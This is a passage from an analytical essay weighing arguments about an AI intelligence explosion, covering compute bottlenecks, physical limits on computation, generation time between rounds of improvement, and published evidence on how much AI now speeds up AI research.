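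The two versions therefore support opposite conclusions, and neither estimate is reliable. The companies don't publish how much computing they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of what the companies used for training. As they acknowledge, this makes the number of large experiments constant in their data, so the second estimate could be badly wrong. The first estimate dropped to 0.89, on the other side of the threshold, when they calculated the price of computing differently.

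Later data cast further doubt on the assumption. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote in 2026, cites an estimate that OpenAI used 90 percent of its research and development computing in 2024 for experiments and 10 percent for final training runs. An error in the assumed ratio would not affect the results if the true ratio had stayed constant, because the method relies on changes over time, but nobody has shown that it did. The 2026 paper calls the earlier findings inconclusive and suggests giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing or, more cheaply, asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing or both.

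Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) had already answered an earlier form of the objection, which borrowed *σ* from other industries. An estimate of about 0.7 for American manufacturing would imply that AI software could never improve more than about six times as fast as today with the present stock of chips, whatever the number or intelligence of the researchers. Estimates for other parts of the economy imply limits between 2 and 100 times. (For the same *σ*, these limits are half those in the first table's top row, because a company can move people to the remaining tasks but has no idle chips to move.)

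Forethought gives several reasons to expect a higher limit in AI research. The economic estimates typically come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. Smarter researchers could design more informative experiments, stop unpromising ones early and learn more from small ones. Forethought, like Eth and Davidson, also argues that better software would let the same chips run more experiments.

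This last point doesn't help if only experiments near the size of the largest models matter, because developers can also use better software to make those models more capable. Forethought replies that the number of such experiments the world could run has fallen over the past ten years, because the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of AI computing. If these experiments were the bottleneck, progress in algorithms should have slowed, but it didn't. This is good evidence against a *σ* near 0 for large experiments. It is weaker evidence about an explosion, because researchers had a growing amount of computing for smaller experiments during those years, which they would not have with a fixed stock of chips.

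Forethought concludes that *σ* is probably between 0.83 and 1. Limited computing power would then do little to slow an explosion at first, but could stop it after a few orders of magnitude of progress. Forethought gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that effective training compute grows 100,000-fold in less than a year without more hardware, and describes its numbers as very tentative.

Training could be a separate bottleneck. Tadepalli cites work by Hans Gundlach and colleagues on improvements that made AI training almost 7,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefits depend on the scale of training account for a factor of 2,700, and the rest for a factor of only about 2.6. If future improvements are like this, automated researchers might invent better algorithms that have little effect until their company has more chips to train with. But *The Economics of Recursive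 Self-Improvement* suggests that developers may have looked for methods that work well at large scale because they expected computing to keep growing. With a fixed stock of chips, they would have reason to look for different methods.

### Stopping an explosion or delaying it

A permanent ceiling on research capacity would end any acceleration, because ideas keep getting harder to find while research effort stops growing. How much progress happens before then depends on how high the ceiling is. The table uses the earlier example in which AI efficiency is tripling every year, *λ* is 0.6 and *β* is 0.5. It assumes that research capacity jumps to the ceiling immediately and stays there.

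| Ceiling on research capacity | Progress in the first year, at the old pace | Time until progress falls back to the old pace | Gain in efficiency by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.1 years | 1.4 years | 16-fold |
| 100 times | 4.1 years | 1.7 years | 250-fold |
| 370 times | 5.5 years | 1.8 years | 1,200-fold |

Davidson and Houlden think a modest explosion, which compresses more than three years of progress into one, is more likely than not. A tenfold ceiling would prevent it, but a hundredfold ceiling would allow it. Compressing ten years into one would require a ceiling of about 25,000-fold, which at a *σ* of 0.61 means that AI would have to do about 98 percent of research tasks. Thorstad's bottleneck is therefore a strong objection to the most dramatic forecasts, but it succeeds against the modest one only if the constraint is nearly as tight as in his example.

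These calculations assume a fixed ceiling, but a real one may rise. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* considers a case in which AI can improve only some of the algorithms used in training. If two processes each account for half the computation used in training, and AI can improve only one of them, training becomes at most twice as efficient, even if that process eventually needs no computation at all. The growth spurt then ends. Progress could speed up again once AI could improve the other process. AI development might then alternate between spurts and stalls, with each bottleneck delaying the next spurt without necessarily preventing it.

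Thorstad has therefore shown that one bottleneck is enough to slow an explosion. To show that it would halt one, he would also need evidence that the bottleneck is tight and won't loosen. He is right that defenders also make a strong assumption, that every essential bottleneck will loosen in time. The growth in time horizons partly supports that assumption for the tasks that people still do. A shortage of chips for experiments is a more serious problem, because better software can't increase the number of chips, and new chip factories take years to build.

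## Physical ceilings and limits on the pace of improvement

Physics could limit how intelligent machines can become, and it could also set a minimum time for each improvement. Thorstad's fourth reason, that finite resources and physical laws limit growth, covers both without separating them. But a high ceiling on intelligence would still allow an explosion that made machines far more intelligent before it ended, whereas a long enough minimum time for each improvement would prevent an explosion even without a ceiling.

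### Size, heat and money

Thorstad's main example is the approaching end of Moore's law. When engineers pack more transistors into the same area, they have to feed more energy through it, and the chip may overheat. New factories cost billions of dollars, which makes it harder for the industry to keep up the pace by spending more. The best transistors are also only about ten times as wide as an atom, which makes them hard to manufacture and exposes them to quantum effects. He expects every route to better AI to run into such obstacles eventually, slowing growth while people look for ways around them.

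The limit on transistor size is further away than the comparison with atoms suggests. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) examines Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of that year. Each of its 80 billion transistors takes up about 10,000 square nanometres, so neighbouring transistors are roughly 100 nanometres apart, or several hundred atoms. But progress in packing them more tightly has become slow. An industry roadmap that the paper cites projects that the spacing between the transistors' switching parts will shrink only from 48 to 38 nanometres by 2037. If transistors shrank by the same proportion in both directions, a chip would hold about 60 percent more of them, whereas under Moore's law the number would double every two years.

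Factory cost is an economic limit, not a physical one. A company can afford a more expensive factory if its chips earn more, and chips that could do researchers' work might earn a great deal. Heat is the most useful of the three constraints for estimating a ceiling, because physicists know the minimum energy that some computations require.

### Landauer's limit

Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued in 1961 that erasing information always produces heat. Suppose a memory cell holds either a 0 or a 1, and the computer resets it to 0 whatever it held before. The cell no longer shows which value it had. As Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, explains, the information has to go somewhere, and if it doesn't go into another part of the computer, it ends up in the random motion of molecules, which is heat. The minimum energy for erasing one bit is

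*E* = *k* *T* ln 2

where *T* is the temperature and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. At room temperature, this comes to about 2.9 × 10^−21 joules, so a joule is enough to erase about 3.5 × 10^20 bits.

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a rough research note, uses Landauer's limit to estimate a ceiling on the efficiency of AI chips. It assumes that a calculation with two 8-bit numbers erases about ten bits, because two numbers go in and only one comes out. A chip at the limit could then do about 3 × 10^19 calculations per joule. The note puts the best chips of early 2025 at about 10^13, which leaves room for a three-million-fold improvement.

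Engineers could not get close to that limit with present chip technology. To estimate how close they could get, Ho and colleagues add up the energy a chip needs for one calculation. Each transistor switch must use between ten and several hundred times Landauer's minimum, or thermal noise would corrupt the result. An efficient chip would switch 30 to 3,000 transistors for each 4-bit calculation. It also has to charge the wires between the transistors, and this may already use more energy than the switching.

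The paper's central estimate is that chips could become about 207 times as energy-efficient as the H100. The uncertainty is a factor of five in either direction, so the possible gain could plausibly be anywhere from 40-fold to 1,000-fold. Energy efficiency has been doubling about every 2.7 years, and at that pace a 207-fold gain would take about 21 years. Any gains since 2023 count towards the 207-fold total.

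This ceiling also limits how cheap computing can become. In 2023 an H100 chip cost about $30,000, and the electricity to run it for five years cost about $3,000. If chips became free but no more efficient, the same computing would still cost an eleventh as much. If they also became 207 times as efficient, the cost would fall to about 1/2,300 of the original, and further savings would require cheaper electricity.

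All these figures assume that chips keep discarding the energy stored in their transistors and wires. Landauer's limit applies only to operations that lose information. Flipping a bit loses none, since flipping it again restores the original value. According to Lloyd, Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that computers could do every computation using only reversible steps. Such machines could in principle go beyond Landauer's limit, but Ho and colleagues exclude them because chip designers would have to change their methods radically.

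### The ultimate laptop

Lloyd asks what the laws of physics would allow a one-kilogram computer to do, regardless of existing technology. In quantum mechanics, a system with average energy *E* takes at least *πħ*/2*E* to change from one state to a clearly different one, where *ħ* is the reduced Planck constant. Each logical operation requires such a change, so the computer can do at most 2*E*/*πħ* operations per second. If it could use all the energy in its mass, *E* = *mc*², the maximum would be about 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second.

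An H100 does about 10^15 calculations per second with 16-bit numbers. Even if each counts as 100,000 elementary operations, Lloyd's limit is more than 10^30 times higher. Closing that gap would take over 100 doublings, or two centuries of Moore's law. Lloyd warns that nobody may ever reach the limit, because nearly all the energy in an ordinary computer is in the mass of its particles. He calls Moore's law "a law of human ingenuity, not of nature", and his calculation gives no reason to think ingenuity will get close to the limit. It does show that the fundamental laws of physics, unlike the limits of chip manufacturing, won't constrain AI in the next few decades.

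Hutter similarly thinks physics will probably prevent a singularity in the strict mathematical sense. But he considers today's computers so far from the physical limits that turning the whole planet into the best possible computer would reasonably approximate one. He adds that engineering difficulties could end the process much earlier, with results no more dramatic than one of the past changes in economic growth that Hanson describes.

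### How much room is left

Developers can increase effective compute with better chips, more chips, or better software, and Forethought estimates the room left for each. The table shows these estimates converted into doublings. The second row includes the gains in the first, and the fifth includes those in the fourth.

| Source of growth | Room left | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| More efficient chips, present technology | 200 times | 8 |
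| More efficient chips, up to Landauer's limit | 3 million times | 22 |
| Better training software | 10^12 times | 40 |
| More chips, using sunlight that reaches Earth | 300,000 times | 18 |
| More chips, using all the Sun's energy | 3 × 10^14 times | 48 |

Even the ceiling in the first row, a thousand times above today's level, leaves room for about ten doublings, which is the growth Thorstad uses to illustrate an explosion. His argument that growth must eventually meet physical limits is sound, but it doesn't count against a thousandfold gain unless those limits are close.

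The software estimate matters most for an explosion on a fixed stock of chips, and it is the least certain. Forethought guesses that a person's brain does about 10^24 calculations in a lifetime of learning, and it expected OpenAI's GPT-6, then a future model, to need about 10^29 for training. If the model's calculations were as useful as the brain's, people would learn 100,000 times as efficiently as the model. The brain is probably not the best possible learner either, since people spend little of their lives in focused study and brains evolved within biological constraints. Forethought allows for another 10,000-fold to 10-billion-fold improvement for this reason, based on an estimate by Davidson and Houlden. The total room for improvement is then between 10^9-fold and 10^15-fold, with 10^12 in the middle.

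A million-fold range is so wide that we should treat the middle figure as little more than a guess. Hutter, by contrast, thought in 2012 that an intelligence explosion with fixed computing power seemed implausible even if the algorithms improved. But he gave no calculation, and a critic who expects software to reach its ceiling early has to explain why people's ability to learn from so little data doesn't indicate what software could do.

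Effective compute is also different from intelligence, and the ceiling on intelligence depends more on the returns to computing than on the physics of chips. If intelligence rose as the 0.6 power of effective compute, as playing strength does in chess, a 10^12-fold increase in effective compute would raise it 16-million-fold. If it rose as the 0.05 power, as the improvement in language models' loss does, the same increase would raise it only fourfold.

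### Ceilings below the physical ones

An explosion could also stop far below the physical limits. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord lists several lower ceilings:

- The best possible silicon chip may be much worse than the best possible computer.
- The best possible neural network may be much less intelligent than another kind of program running on the same hardware.
- Training data may lack knowledge that people rarely write down, such as practical skills or the details of a particular situation.
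- The AI system that starts the process may have weaknesses that prevent it from getting any further.

Ord observes that people sometimes describe the outcome of an explosion as if the machines would be all-knowing or perfectly rational. These ceilings weaken that assumption. Even an ideal reasoner would have to do experiments to learn about the world, and could lose a game if the other player had too large an advantage. If explosions can stop at lower ceilings, different explosions could end at different levels, depending on the kind of AI that started them.

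Such ceilings need not be permanent. A system that had reached the limits of neural networks might discover a better kind of program, just as engineers might replace silicon. But Thorstad is right that growth could slow during the search for a replacement. Whether the slowdown lasts weeks or decades depends on the second kind of limit, the time that improvements take.

### Generation time

Most growth models treat self-improvement as smooth, with every tiny gain in capability immediately making further progress slightly faster. Real AI systems improve in steps, because researchers have to find an improvement and build or train the new system before it can help with the next round. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time, a term he borrows from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions.

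He compares the process to the howl of a microphone placed too close to its loudspeaker. The speaker amplifies the sound, which travels back to the microphone and gets amplified again. If the two are 30 metres apart, sound takes about a tenth of a second to cross the gap, so the volume rises in steps of that length. We hardly notice such short steps, so a smooth equation describes the noise well enough. But a round of AI improvement can take months or years, and a smooth equation can then be badly misleading.

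Ray Solomonoff's example from 1985 shows what happens when the rounds get shorter. Suppose computing speed doubles every two years, and AI systems then take over the research that keeps this going. Once their computers are twice as fast, the AI researchers also work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year. The one after that takes six months, then three months, and so on. The total time is

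2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

so infinitely many doublings would be over by year 4. The first ten, a thousandfold gain, would finish about a day and a half before the end. The 16th doubling would take only half an hour. No company could design, manufacture and install a new generation of chips in that time, even if its researchers thought at unlimited speed. The limit on pace would therefore stop the process long before 100 doublings had brought it to the ceiling that Lloyd calculated.

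Hutter calls this the most compelling argument for a singularity. He points out that if the argument works, Moore's law implies its own breakdown through acceleration, not through the slowdown people usually expect. But Ord notes several obstacles besides the time it takes to make chips. Chip research has needed more and more researchers and capital, and the improvements must eventually reach physical limits.

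### What a singularity requires

Ord works out exactly how fast the rounds would have to shrink. Let *T*ₙ be the length of round *n* and Δ*A*ₙ the gain in capability during that round. He proves that capability goes to infinity at a definite date if, and only if, two conditions hold:

*T*₁ + *T*₂ + *T*₃ + … is finite

Δ*A*₁ + Δ*A*₂ + Δ*A*₃ + … is infinite

The first condition means that infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time, and the second means that the gains add up without bound. Both are necessary, because finitely many rounds can bring only a finite gain, and even infinitely many rounds can't raise capability without limit if their gains have a finite sum.

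The first condition is surprisingly strict. In the table below, the first round always takes one year, and later rounds shrink at different speeds.

| Length of round *n*, in years | Time for 10 rounds | Time for 1,000 rounds | Time for infinitely many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 years | 1,000 years | never finished |
| 1/*n* | 2.9 years | 7.5 years | never finished |
| 1/*n*^1.01 | 2.9 years | 7.3 years | 101 years |
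| 1/*n*² | 1.5 years | 1.6 years | 1.6 years |
| half the previous round | 2.0 years | 2.0 years | 2 years |

If round *n* takes 1/*n* years, there can be no singularity, however much capability increases each round. A singularity becomes possible if round *n* takes 1/*n*^1.01 years, even if it adds only 1/*n* to capability, because those shrinking gains still add up without bound. After 1,000 rounds, the two schedules differ by only a few months. An observer who measured the length of every round could not tell which schedule the process was following, because any measurement error would hide the difference.

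The robotics researcher Hans Moravec had found part of this result earlier. He found that a singularity occurs if the *n*th generation of machines works *n*² times as fast as the first, but not if it works only *n* times as fast. Solomonoff's argument therefore doesn't require computing speed to keep doubling, but speed must keep rising without limit, and all the work in each round must speed up with it.

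### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

If no round can be shorter than some minimum, however small, the first condition fails and there can be no singularity. But growth could still be so fast that the minimum would be little comfort to people living through it. Suppose each round takes a month and adds the square of the system's present capability. Starting from 1, capability would be 2 after one month, then 6, 42 and 1,806. After six months it would be about 10 trillion. The continuous version of the same rule, d*A*/d*t* = *A*², would reach infinity at the end of the first month.

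Growth can also outrun every exponential without being nearly so violent. Ord imagines that we observe some measure of intelligence growing by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the third. Someone familiar with economic models of AI might conclude that the growth is hyperbolic and heading for a singularity. But if the growth rate keeps rising by ten percentage points a month, it is 10*t* percent in month *t*, which is a finite number at every date. Treating this as a smooth process gives

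d*A*/d*t* = 0.1 *t* *A*

and the solution, starting from 1, is

*A* = *e*^(0.05*t*²)

This is also finite at every date. The formula is only approximate, because it assumes continuous growth instead of one increase a month.

| Month | Formula | Increases once a month |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 6 | 6.0 | 5.8 |
| 12 | 1,300 | 310 |
| 24 | 3 trillion | 81 million |

Intelligence on this measure grows a thousandfold in about a year, whichever column we use. So a defender of the singularity hypothesis can predict growth as large and fast as Thorstad finds implausible without predicting a mathematical singularity. According to Ord, once a model includes generation time, growth is normally faster than exponential but never infinite, provided that each round's gain rises more than proportionally with capability or the rounds keep getting shorter.

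### How short a round could be

Each round of improvement takes some minimum time because it includes at least one logical operation, and by Lloyd's formula an operation can't be instantaneous in a machine with limited energy. In a one-kilogram computer, an operation takes at least about 2 × 10^−51 seconds. Together with Ord's theorem, this minimum rules out a literal singularity in computing power or in the capabilities that depend on it. But it is far too small to help estimate how fast real AI systems could improve.

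The minimum practical time for an improvement depends on what the AI system is improving. Ord gives rough figures. Redesigning a scaffold, the software that supplies an AI model with tools and instructions, might take seconds. Designing a better method of pretraining, the long first stage of a model's training, takes months. Developing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique that prints the finest patterns on today's chips, could take decades. Making more chips takes years when it requires a new factory.

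The shortest rounds of improvement probably have the lowest ceilings. An AI system could redesign its own scaffold thousands of times a day, but Ord expects the gains to run out soon if the model inside the scaffold stays the same. Most of the software improvements in Forethought's estimate concern training, where each round takes much longer. Rounds that add new factories and power stations are slower still, but they can multiply the gains from everything else.

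Developers can use software improvements to shorten a training run, but they can't then use the same improvements to train a better model. Suppose a run takes three months, and researchers make training ten times as efficient. With the same chips, they could train an equally capable model in nine days, or train for another three months with ten times as much effective compute. A company that always chose the second option would make large gains per round but would not shorten its generation time. This choice affects whether a singularity is mathematically possible, but a company that wanted the fastest progress would care about the combined effect of gain per round and generation time. The table shows how long a thousandfold gain would take.

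| Length of each round | 10% gain per round | Doubling per round | Tenfold gain per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 73 years | 10 years | 3 years |
| 3 months | 18 years | 2.5 years | 9 months |
| 1 month | 6 years | 10 months | 3 months |
| 1 week | 17 months | 10 weeks | 3 weeks |

If each round of improvement takes three months, growth could be anything from slower than the recent pace of AI progress to explosive. To tell which is more likely, researchers would have to measure both the gain from each round and its length, or generation time. Ord suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for the later stage of training on problems with checkable answers.

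### The supply of chips and electricity

Thorstad's best point about pace concerns bottlenecks. To make better hardware, companies have to mine materials, build factories and specialised equipment, and generate a lot of electricity. He accepts that these processes could become faster, but not that they could all become thousands of times more efficient overnight. This is convincing for any intelligence explosion that depends on making more or better chips, since intelligent planning can't eliminate the time it takes to move materials, install machines and test their output.

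Electricity may become a constraint well before chips reach their physical limits. Forethought estimates that AI chips used between 0.1 and 0.3 percent of the world's electricity in early 2025, and that this share could perhaps rise a hundredfold. According to one estimate discussed earlier, the computing power for running AI models grows 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, if energy efficiency keeps doubling every 2.7 years, electricity use would almost double each year and grow a hundredfold in about seven years. Beyond that, growth at the same pace would require the world to expand its whole energy supply.

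Forethought estimates that solar power on Earth could in principle supply about 3,000 times as much energy as the economy now captures. But at the same rate of growth, electricity use would exhaust that increase in another 12 years, so companies would have to build solar panels and power lines extraordinarily fast. Even an expansion that used a small fraction of this energy could therefore be far too large for industry to complete in time.

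Limits on hardware supply are the smallest threat to a software explosion because it needs no new chips, but a shortage of chips for experiments could still slow it.

### From acceleration to saturation

Ord combines the two kinds of limit in a sketch of how an explosion might unfold. At first, people do the research and capability grows exponentially at a human pace. As AI takes over more of the work, the rounds of improvement get shorter and the growth rate rises. When the rounds can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again, but much faster than before. Finally, capability approaches its ceiling and levels off.

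Solomonoff's example shows how a minimum generation time affects such a process. The table starts with the same two-year doubling, and each round then takes half as long as the previous one until it reaches the minimum. The table ignores any increase in the research needed for later doublings. The last column uses Forethought's central estimate for software, a ceiling of 10^12, as an example of a distant limit.

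| Shortest possible round | Growth per year once rounds stop shrinking | Thousandfold gain | Gain of 10^12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years (no acceleration) | 1.4-fold | 20 years | 80 years |
| 6 months | 4-fold | 7 years | 22 years |
| 3 months | 16-fold | 5.3 years | 12.8 years |
| 1 month | about 4,100-fold | 4.3 years | 6.8 years |
| no minimum | – | 4.0 years | 4.0 years |

With a minimum of three months, the acceleration ends after less than four years, when capability has grown only 16-fold. Most of the growth then happens during the steady exponential phase. The minimum delays a thousandfold gain by a little over a year compared with the singularity case. An early end to the acceleration therefore doesn't imply that the total gain will be small.

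The ceiling might give little warning. In the simplest model of levelling off, the logistic curve, the growth rate is

*k* (1 − *A*/*K*)

where *k* is the original rate, *A* is the present capability and *K* is the ceiling. At a thousandth of the ceiling, growth has slowed by only 0.1 percent, and at an eighth of it, by 12.5 percent. Nearly all the slowing happens in the last three doublings. If AI follows such a curve, continued fast growth tells us little about how far away the ceiling is, which supports Thorstad's warning against projecting past growth into the future. But the same model also leaves his opponents room for rapid growth until shortly before the end. Other kinds of limit could slow progress earlier, for example if systems became steadily harder to improve as they grew more complex.

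Physics thus rules out the literal singularity but leaves open a large, fast and finite rise in capability. In Davidson and Houlden's forecasts, limits on the pace of improvement matter more in practice than the ultimate ceiling. Suppose AI software has been becoming three times as efficient each year. Compressing three years of progress into one would then require a 27-fold gain, and compressing ten years would require about 59,000-fold. Even Forethought's lowest estimate of how much software could improve, a billionfold, would leave room for both.

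The time needed to train and test new AI systems is a better argument against a software explosion than the size of atoms or the heat of chips. If each round of improvement took three months, each of the four rounds in a year would have to bring a 2.3-fold gain to fit three years of progress into that year, and almost a 16-fold gain to fit ten. To fit in ten years of progress with smaller gains per round, AI systems would have to put many improvements to use without waiting for a full training run.

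## Measured evidence of AI speeding up AI research

AI companies now use their own systems for much of the work of building the next ones, and have begun to publish figures on how much. These figures could help meet Thorstad's demand for evidence, but only if they show that AI makes progress faster, because a company could hand most of its research to AI without getting better systems any sooner.

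### What would count as evidence

AI progress can speed up without self-improvement if companies add chips, money or people. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* therefore defines a self-sustaining acceleration as one that needs no growth in these outside inputs. Nobody has been able to observe AI progress without such growth. The paper cites estimates that the staff of leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025 and that the supply of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. To isolate AI's contribution, we have to estimate how fast progress would have been without it.

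*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that growing AI participation in research doesn't by itself demonstrate sustained improvement, and that improving one component of a system does not necessarily make the system better at research. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) proposes a stricter test. An AI system must help build a successor that either needs less effort for the next improvement of similar size or gets a bigger improvement from the same resources, and this must continue from one system to the next.

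That test is stricter than the singularity hypothesis requires, because progress can accelerate even if each improvement takes more work than the last. The hypothesis depends most on the yearly pace of progress, after allowing for growth in chips, money and people.

### Capability trends since 2024

Epoch AI reports that the best score on its Capabilities Index rose about 90 percent faster after April 2024 than before. Since then, the best score has risen at a fairly steady 14 to 16 points a year. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and its GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026.

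METR's time horizon also grew faster. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a doubling time of 89 days (about 17-fold growth a year) on data since 2024, compared with about 196 days (about 3.6-fold) on all METR's data since 2019. A correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 percent. Among its newest measurements, METR put Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because its tasks aren't long enough. The test therefore can't show whether growth has sped up again since the spring of 2026.

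The index has therefore moved from one steady pace to a faster one, whereas in an intelligence explosion the pace would keep rising. The timing also makes AI an unlikely cause of the change. The field's pace nearly doubled in early 2024, when Anthropic's staff were still using chatbots to generate short snippets of code and copying them into their text editors, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*. Coding agents that could write whole files came only in 2025 and 2026.

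Chips and ordinary research could explain the recent pace on their own. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* uses Epoch AI's data to estimate that a model's index score rises about 15 points for every tenfold increase in training compute, and it assumes that a tenfold gain in algorithmic efficiency has the same effect. If training compute grows fourfold a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, which was roughly their pace before 2024, effective compute grows 12-fold a year and the index should rise by about 16 points. That is the top of the observed range, so there is no extra progress to attribute to AI.

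This is only a rough check, because the same calculation overestimates the pace before April 2024, when the index was rising by about 8 points a year. There is also little public information about the computing power used to train models since 2024. If that computing power grew more slowly than fourfold, something else must have made up the difference, possibly AI assistance.

AI's contribution could also be growing even if the pace of progress is steady. If ideas are getting harder to find, progress might have slowed without AI. But test scores may also exaggerate progress. According to Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, AI companies commonly create training data that closely resembles popular tests, which improves their models' performance on those tests more than their general ability.

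### Reports from inside the laboratories

The most detailed figures on automation come from Anthropic, which in September 2026 published a prototype index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 for no AI involvement to AL5 for full autonomy. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning that it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26 percent of the work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent of the work was at or above AL3, the level at which AI does large parts of a task under close human direction, and none was at AL5.

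Outsiders can't check these ratings. Anthropic sorted its research into 378 kinds of task and weighted each by the staff time it took, but Tadepalli notes that it published only the totals. Anthropic also used its own models to make the ratings.

Even if the 26 percent figure is accurate, research may not be much faster. Suppose Claude could do that share of the work without supervision and in unlimited quantity. By the formula for partly automated research, capacity would rise at most 1.35-fold if research needs every kind of work in fixed proportions, and about 2.2-fold if the elasticity of substitution is 0.61. Claude also saves time on tasks where it only collaborates, so Anthropic's total gain could be larger. But the company's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, also from September 2026, finds that AI has not caused a sustained doubling of the pace of progress. Together, Anthropic's two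 reports suggest that AI has changed who does the research much more than how fast it advances.

Anthropic also reports that Claude writes more than 80 percent of the code added to the company's products and systems, and that each engineer added about eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. More code doesn't necessarily mean proportionally more progress. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it, so review has become the constraint. Anthropic calls this an example of Amdahl's law, the arithmetic behind Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks.

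Anthropic measured research judgment, which a count of code leaves out, by comparing Claude's decisions about AI research with those of human researchers. Claude models released in 2025 did better than the researchers half the time, and Mythos Preview did better 64 percent of the time in April 2026. This weakens the view that AI can only carry out other people's ideas, although Anthropic was testing its own product.

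OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern", a system for well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still direct it and choose what to study. OpenAI had reported in July that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. OpenAI wouldn't use scarce computing this way unless it expected a benefit, but the figure doesn't measure how much research progress resulted.

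### Tests by outsiders

Researchers outside the companies have found less dramatic results. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote those papers rejected both results. A repeat of one case with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome. Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate, but they suggest that agents can run a study without being able to produce a good one.

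METR tested a narrower skill with the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that participants' 82 improvements had made training 33 times as fast. METR estimated that people needed about 16 hours, or $2,500, for each further 1 percent gain, and spent most of that time on failed ideas. Six AI models then tried to improve an already highly optimised version on a budget of up to $10,000, and AI agents have so far made only small contributions. At the human rate, that budget would buy only about a 4 percent gain, so the test doesn't show what AI could do with far more resources.

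OpenAI's own data may also be less favourable than its announcement. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), the writer Ramez Naam reads OpenAI's chart of performance on real research tasks as flat. If he is right, OpenAI's systems may have become useful enough to count as interns without its newer models getting much better at this work. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd thinks AI has made AI researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to cause a large acceleration.

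These mixed results fit a distinction in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* between narrow and broad capabilities. A feedback loop needs only the narrow abilities that improve algorithms, and many of those produce results a computer can easily check. The paper reports that recent models generally do better on optimisation problems than people given 8 to 40 hours, but rarely solve complex debugging problems. AI could therefore speed up the search for efficient algorithms without improving equally at less well-defined work. Such a loop would be real self-improvement, but it would support the singularity hypothesis, which is about general intelligence, only if the gains spread beyond those narrow abilities.

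### Is the feedback strong enough to sustain itself?

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* is the most direct attempt to answer this question with recent data. With capability measured on Epoch AI's index, its three-part condition for a self-sustaining acceleration becomes:

returns to research × extra research effort per index point × index points per unit of algorithmic progress > 1

One unit of algorithmic progress here multiplies efficiency by *e*, or about 2.7, and raises the index by about 6.5 points. The paper sets the returns to research at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The condition then holds if each extra point increases research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15 percent.

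To estimate how much AI adds, the economists compare Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025 and scored 16 points lower. They assume that AI gave researchers no clear benefit at the earlier date, since one influential study from that period found that it made experienced programmers less productive. Anthropic's staff later estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. That is a compound gain of about 9 percent per point, which is too little for a self-sustaining acceleration. Researchers would have had to become about 12 times as productive to reach that threshold.

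According to the paper, the fourfold estimate is very likely too high. In a METR survey, technical workers estimated their own productivity gains at 1.4- to 2-fold, or only 2 to 4 percent per point. Research effort also grows less than people's productivity, because experiments need computing power. If labour has a weight of one third, a fourfold gain in labour raises research effort only 1.6-fold, or about 3 percent per point.

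The threshold is also uncertain, because it depends on how fast algorithms are improving. The table shows how the threshold changes with other published estimates of that rate, assuming research effort still triples every year.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Returns to research | Extra effort needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.4 | 42% |
| 2.5-fold | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
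| 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

The first two estimates are for pretraining at small and large scale, and the last two cover the whole process of building a model. If the tenfold estimate is right, the threshold falls to 7 percent, and a gain of 9 percent would be enough. But research effort may also have grown more than threefold, because OpenAI now uses much more computing for AI-written code. If effort had also grown tenfold, the returns would be back at 1 and the threshold at 15 percent.

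The 9 percent is also an average over more than a year. The economists expect that the gain per point has been rising, since moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2. For example, if productivity had doubled over the latest four points, the current gain would be about 17 percent a point, above the paper's threshold, even though the average was still 9 percent.

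The paper concludes that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration but seems to be strengthening. METR (2026) published a note in which two of its nine authors call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They consider several bottlenecks that could keep an acceleration from lasting, but they don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

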